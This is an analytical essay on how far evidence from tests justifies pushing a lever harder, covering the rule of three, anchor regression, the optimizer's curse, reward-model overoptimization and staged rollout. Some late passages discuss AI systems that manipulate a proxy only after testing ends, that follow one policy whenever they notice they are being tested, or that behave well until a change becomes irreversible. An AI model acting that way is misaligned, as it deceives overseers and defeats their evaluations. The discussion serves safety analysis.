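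Reducing the cap can make a useless lever look like a case of regime breakdown. Suppose someone halves the push on a useless lever after each disappointing year. There is never a gain, and the total loss approaches 10, but the yearly loss falls from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, as if the earlier pushes had merely been too strong. The smaller push does better than the larger one in both cases, but only under regime breakdown can it do better than no push at all.

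The HDL trials could have misled people in this way. Dalcetrapib raised HDL much less than torcetrapib did, and its patients fared better, though no better than patients on placebo. Someone who compared only the two drugs might have concluded that the remedy was to raise HDL more gently.

In treating anaemia in kidney disease, the opposite mistake would have been to give up the drugs altogether after the trials of high haemoglobin targets. Patients would have lost the relief from fatigue and needed more transfusions. Setting a ceiling on haemoglobin instead preserved the drugs' benefits.

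The cost of a useless push also includes whatever the same effort could have achieved elsewhere. If a replacement lever would reliably gain g for each unit of effort, using the old lever means giving up g whether or not its link is real. The condition for using it becomes

p > (c + g)/(β + c)

With β = 1 and c = 0.5 as before, the required probability rises from 0.33 to 0.5 if a replacement gains 0.25 per unit, and to 0.67 if it gains 0.5. A cap is therefore harder to justify when there is a promising replacement. Without a replacement, discarding a doubtful lever saves only the direct cost of pushing it.

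A fixed standard of proof ignores all these differences. Brock, Durlauf and West (2003) criticize the habit of judging a policy by whether its estimated effect is statistically significant, and recommend comparing the losses that each policy would bring under the different models that might be true. In the decision model, someone who refuses to push until the link is 95% likely to be real is acting as if a useless unit of push cost 19 times as much as a useful one gains. That may be right for a drug with deadly side effects, but it is far too strict for a lever that costs a few minutes of someone's time. (Statistical significance at the 5% level doesn't mean that the link is 95% likely to be real, either, since that also depends on how plausible the link was before the test.)

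## How much trust do passed tests earn for a lever believed to be invariant?

Trusting a lever means believing that pushing it moves the goal and will still do so at the largest push one plans to use. Woodward likewise describes a relationship as invariant over a range. In the decision model, p is confidence in the link, and the hazard λ is doubt about how far it holds. A test at a small push can raise p a great deal, but it provides almost no information about λ.

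### What one passed test changes

Suppose a developer thinks a lever has a 50% chance of working and tests it at a push of 10. The test detects a real effect 80% of the time, and 5% of useless levers pass by luck. Out of 200 such levers, 80 of the 100 that work would pass, and so would 5 of the 100 useless ones. A lever that passes therefore has an 80/85, or 94%, chance of working.

In the decision model with λ = 0.01, this raises the best push from 10 to about 45. If the link is real, a push of 45 has a 30% chance of crossing the edge. The test included no push above 10, so the extra distance comes entirely from the assumed hazard. With λ = 0.02, the same pass would leave the best push at 10, and a push of 45 would have an expected loss of about 4.

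A second pass, on an independent test, raises p to 0.996 and the best push to almost 50. But repeated tests often share a fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the graders favour the change for its own sake, in which case even a useless lever always passes. The first pass then raises p to only 0.85, and a second pass with the same graders raises it to 0.87.

To gain confidence in the range, the developer has to test larger pushes. If the lever also passes at 20, the best push is still about 46, but the chance of crossing the edge falls from 30% to 23%. She learns little about the hazard λ, because a real link has a 90% chance of surviving an increase in push from 10 to 20 if λ is 0.01 and an 82% chance if it is 0.02. The lever would have to survive about 70 units of previously untested push to double the odds in favour of the lower hazard. She may learn faster from similar levers whose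 edges are already known.

### The rule of three

Some tests count failures instead of measuring an average effect. If each of n independent trials fails with probability π, the chance that none fails is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for small clinical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the formula gives a value close to 3/n, hence the name "rule of three". *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 clean trials put the failure rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean a thousand failures in a million uses.

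The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that nobody saw in trials, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. The opposite mistake is to treat the absence of observed harm as proof of safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

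The rule is also of little use when the failures occur even without the thing being tested. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, then by the rule, the rate would have been below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a population even without the drug, so they added comparison groups.

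Above all, the limit applies only to the strengths and conditions tested. Three hundred trials without a failure at a push of 10 put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate at that strength, but no limit on the rate at 20. Spreading the trials over ten strengths leaves 30 for each, which raises the upper limit at each strength to about 10%. If failures can only become more common as the push grows, the limit found at the largest push also holds at smaller ones. It is then best to run all the trials at the largest push one intends to use, provided that testing it is acceptable.

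*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

### Anchor regression

Statisticians have a method that makes the intended range explicit. Ordinary regression predicts an outcome Y from a variable X using their whole correlation, including any part that comes from hidden common causes. Instrumental-variables regression uses only the variation in X that comes from an outside variable, one that affects Y through X alone. It recovers the causal effect, as Mendelian randomization does with gene variants. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method that lies between the two:

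1. Choose an anchor A, a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the batch in which an experiment took place.
2. For a candidate coefficient b, split the prediction error Y − bX into the part that A predicts and the remainder.
3. Choose the b that minimizes the average squared remainder plus γ times the average square of the part that A predicts.

With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. As γ grows without limit, it becomes instrumental-variables regression.

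In their example, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden cause, and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, because raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. Ordinary regression gives 1.67, since a high X also signals a high H. Working out the quantity in step 3 gives

γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

which is lowest at b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2), or 1.29 for γ = 5.

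Now suppose that an outside force sets the anchor's contribution to X at t. The average squared prediction error is the same expression with t² in place of γ. It grows with t², so the coefficient for γ = 5 minimizes the worst error over all shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for linear systems in general, as long as the shifts run in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. These are the errors in the example:

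| Shift in X | Ordinary regression (b = 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2.24 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

The correlation predicts better than the causal effect when shifts are weak. If shifts may be arbitrarily strong, the causal coefficient is needed, because only its error stays constant as the shifts grow. The causal coefficient is also the right one for estimating the gain from raising X by any amount. Raising X by 10 raises Y by 10, while ordinary regression predicts a rise of 16.7.

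Even the causal coefficient doesn't protect predictions against every disturbance. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden cause instead of X, and the causal coefficient predicted worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

### A range that rests on an assumption

Anchor regression lets the user choose γ, which sets the range of shifts its guarantee covers. That range can extend far beyond the training data because the method assumes that every relationship is linear. The method accounts for doubt about the link, but not for the possibility that the link stops holding beyond some point.

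*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies settings where the function from causes to outcome stays the same when someone intervenes on the causes. If the intervention moves the causes outside the values in the data, predicting the outcome requires strong assumptions about the function's shape. The paper's own method assumes that the function continues in a straight line beyond the data. So even complete certainty that the function stays the same isn't enough to predict the response to a larger intervention.

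Anchor regression appears to work well beyond its training range in one climate study. In *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022) used it to estimate the warming influence of carbon dioxide from simulated temperature maps while the sun's strength varied. The solar variations were up to 6 watts per square metre in the training data and 25 in the test data. Under the strong variations, anchor regression had a typical error of 0.62 watts per square metre, compared with 1.32 for the ordinary method. When the sun stayed constant, its error was slightly higher than the ordinary method's, at 0.42 compared with 0.33.

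However, Székely and colleagues had made the weak solar variations by scaling down the pattern from the strong ones. This made the response to the sun close to linear by construction, so the test couldn't have revealed an edge between 6 and 25.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) reports that anchor regression's improvements on real hospital records were much smaller than the differences in error between sources of patients. The method helped most where patients differed most from those in the training data.

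The protected range can also be narrower than the user thinks. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, studied anchors that researchers can measure only with noise. If a share ρ of the measurement's variance comes from the anchor, the largest protected shift falls from √γ to √(1 + (γ − 1)ρ), in units of the anchor's standard deviation. With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, it falls from 2.24 to 1.73. The user can't work out ρ from a single noisy measurement, and so can't tell how much the range has shrunk, but two measurements with independent errors solve the problem.

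### Choosing the best-looking lever

An optimizer usually compares many levers and picks the one with the best results, and some of that lever's lead is usually luck. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), which credits the term "optimizer's curse" to Smith and Winkler (2006), derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value.

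Searching widely lowers confidence in the link, because most candidates in a wide search don't work. The developer's pass raised the probability to 94% only because she began at 50%. If one candidate in ten works, a pass on the same test raises it to 64%, and if one in a hundred works, to only 14%.

Choosing the lever with the highest estimated edge also makes a safety margin less reliable. Suppose ten levers all have their true edge at 10, and each edge is estimated with a standard error of 1. A developer who tests a single lever and pushes it to 90% of its estimated edge crosses the true edge 13% of the time. If she instead tests all ten and pushes the one with the highest estimate to 90% of that estimate, she crosses it 76% of the time. The highest of ten estimates is about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and the highest of a million is almost 5 too high. A stronger optimizer,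 which selects from more levers, therefore needs a wider margin for the same quality of test.

Researchers often overlook that estimating a policy's benefit with a model fitted to data can indicate large benefits that don't exist, even when the method's usual justifications hold. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this problem and examines 55 papers from *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy. All but two estimated the benefit this way.

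An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. If the winner really is the best option, regret is zero however inflated its estimate. The inflation therefore may not affect which lever a person should use, but it still matters when she decides how far to push it.

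In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe correcting each estimate by pulling it toward typical values by an amount that depends on its noise. This removes the predictable disappointment if the assumed distribution of true values is right, but they doubt it will be right for options that someone has optimized to look good under that distribution. Testing the chosen lever again on new data is simpler, because the new results don't share the luck that got the lever chosen.

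### Routes that nobody tested

A test also validates only the particular way it moved the proxy. Suppose editors lengthen answers by adding 50 words of explanation, and graders prefer the longer versions. An optimizer rewarded for length may add 50 words more easily by repeating the last paragraph. The proxy moves by the same amount as in the test, but the editors' results aren't evidence about repetition, so p for repetition is whatever it was before the test.

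A limit on KL divergence doesn't rule this out. Gao and colleagues point out that an extremely small but well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small. It is safer to restrict how the model is changed as well as how much, for example by steering along one tested direction at one layer instead of training the model to raise the reading by any available means.

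Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating their own curves. Their formula for best-of-n sampling had correctly predicted results well beyond the data it was based on, which is a better test of range than most levers get. But they thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak to manipulate the reward model strategically, and expected the formulas might break down for models that could. Current models are far more capable, so this warning matters more now than it did in 2022.

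Demski and Garrabrant explain why weak optimization may give no sign of such a failure. A large enough space of options will include some that act strategically, and these have no reason to start manipulating the proxy until testing is over. More tests may not help either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that follows a single policy whenever it notices it is being tested. However many kinds of evidence the testers combine, they can't learn more about the model's safety than that one policy reveals.

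### Raising the push in stages

The alternative to extrapolating is to raise the push in stages, as in early stopping, and go back if the goal has fallen. Suppose that in the decision model the link is certain and λ is 0.02, so the best single choice is to stop at 10 and gain 10 a year. Trying 20 for a year has an 82% chance of gaining 20 and an 18% chance of losing 50, for an average gain of 7.3, which is worse than stopping at 10.

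If the push is reversible, though, failure means a one-time loss of 60 compared with staying at 10, while success adds 10 every year. The expected gain from the trial is 5.5 over two years and 71 over ten. A developer can therefore reasonably explore a range she wouldn't yet commit to.

Many projects already train reward models this way. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model can become inaccurate at high rewards because its training data came from the initial language model, whose answers earned low rewards. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements in each round works but is slow and expensive.

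In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four such rounds on a language model with 410 million parameters. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each round, this model compared pairs of the current language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons and optimized the language model against the smaller reward model.

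Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. For most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. In their formula for the gain from splitting training into rounds, Gao and colleagues assume that the constants stay the same across rounds.

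Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for each round. Restarting from the original model was robust but limited how flexibly they could optimize. When they continued from the latest model, or from a blend of earlier ones, training often failed to recover from damage done in an early round. So besides measuring the goal again, the developers needed an undamaged copy of the language model to return to. They could then discard the damaged one and keep the improved reward model.

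### When a stage can't be undone

If the trial at 20 does permanent damage, a failure causes a loss of 60 every year instead of once. The trial is then worse on average than staying at 10, whether over two years or fifty. Investigators stopped the torcetrapib trial early, as a staged approach requires, but the drug had already killed some patients.

*R-BED* holds that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would forbid almost any push that might do such harm, since no number of clean trials brings the upper limit on the failure rate to zero. In practice, someone has to decide what rate is low enough, and the rule of three then gives the number of trials. If failures past the edge occur once in a thousand uses, a stage of 100 trials will show no failures 90% of the time. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials at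 every stage, and a developer can find the edge this way only by causing the harm.

Delayed harm causes similar trouble even when each stage is reversible. If harm takes three stages to appear, people will have pushed the lever about three stages past the point where it became harmful before they see a reason to stop. Each stage has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, which may be years for a drug.

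Pushing in stages also fails against a system that behaves well until people can no longer reverse the push. It passes every stage before that point, however small the stages are.
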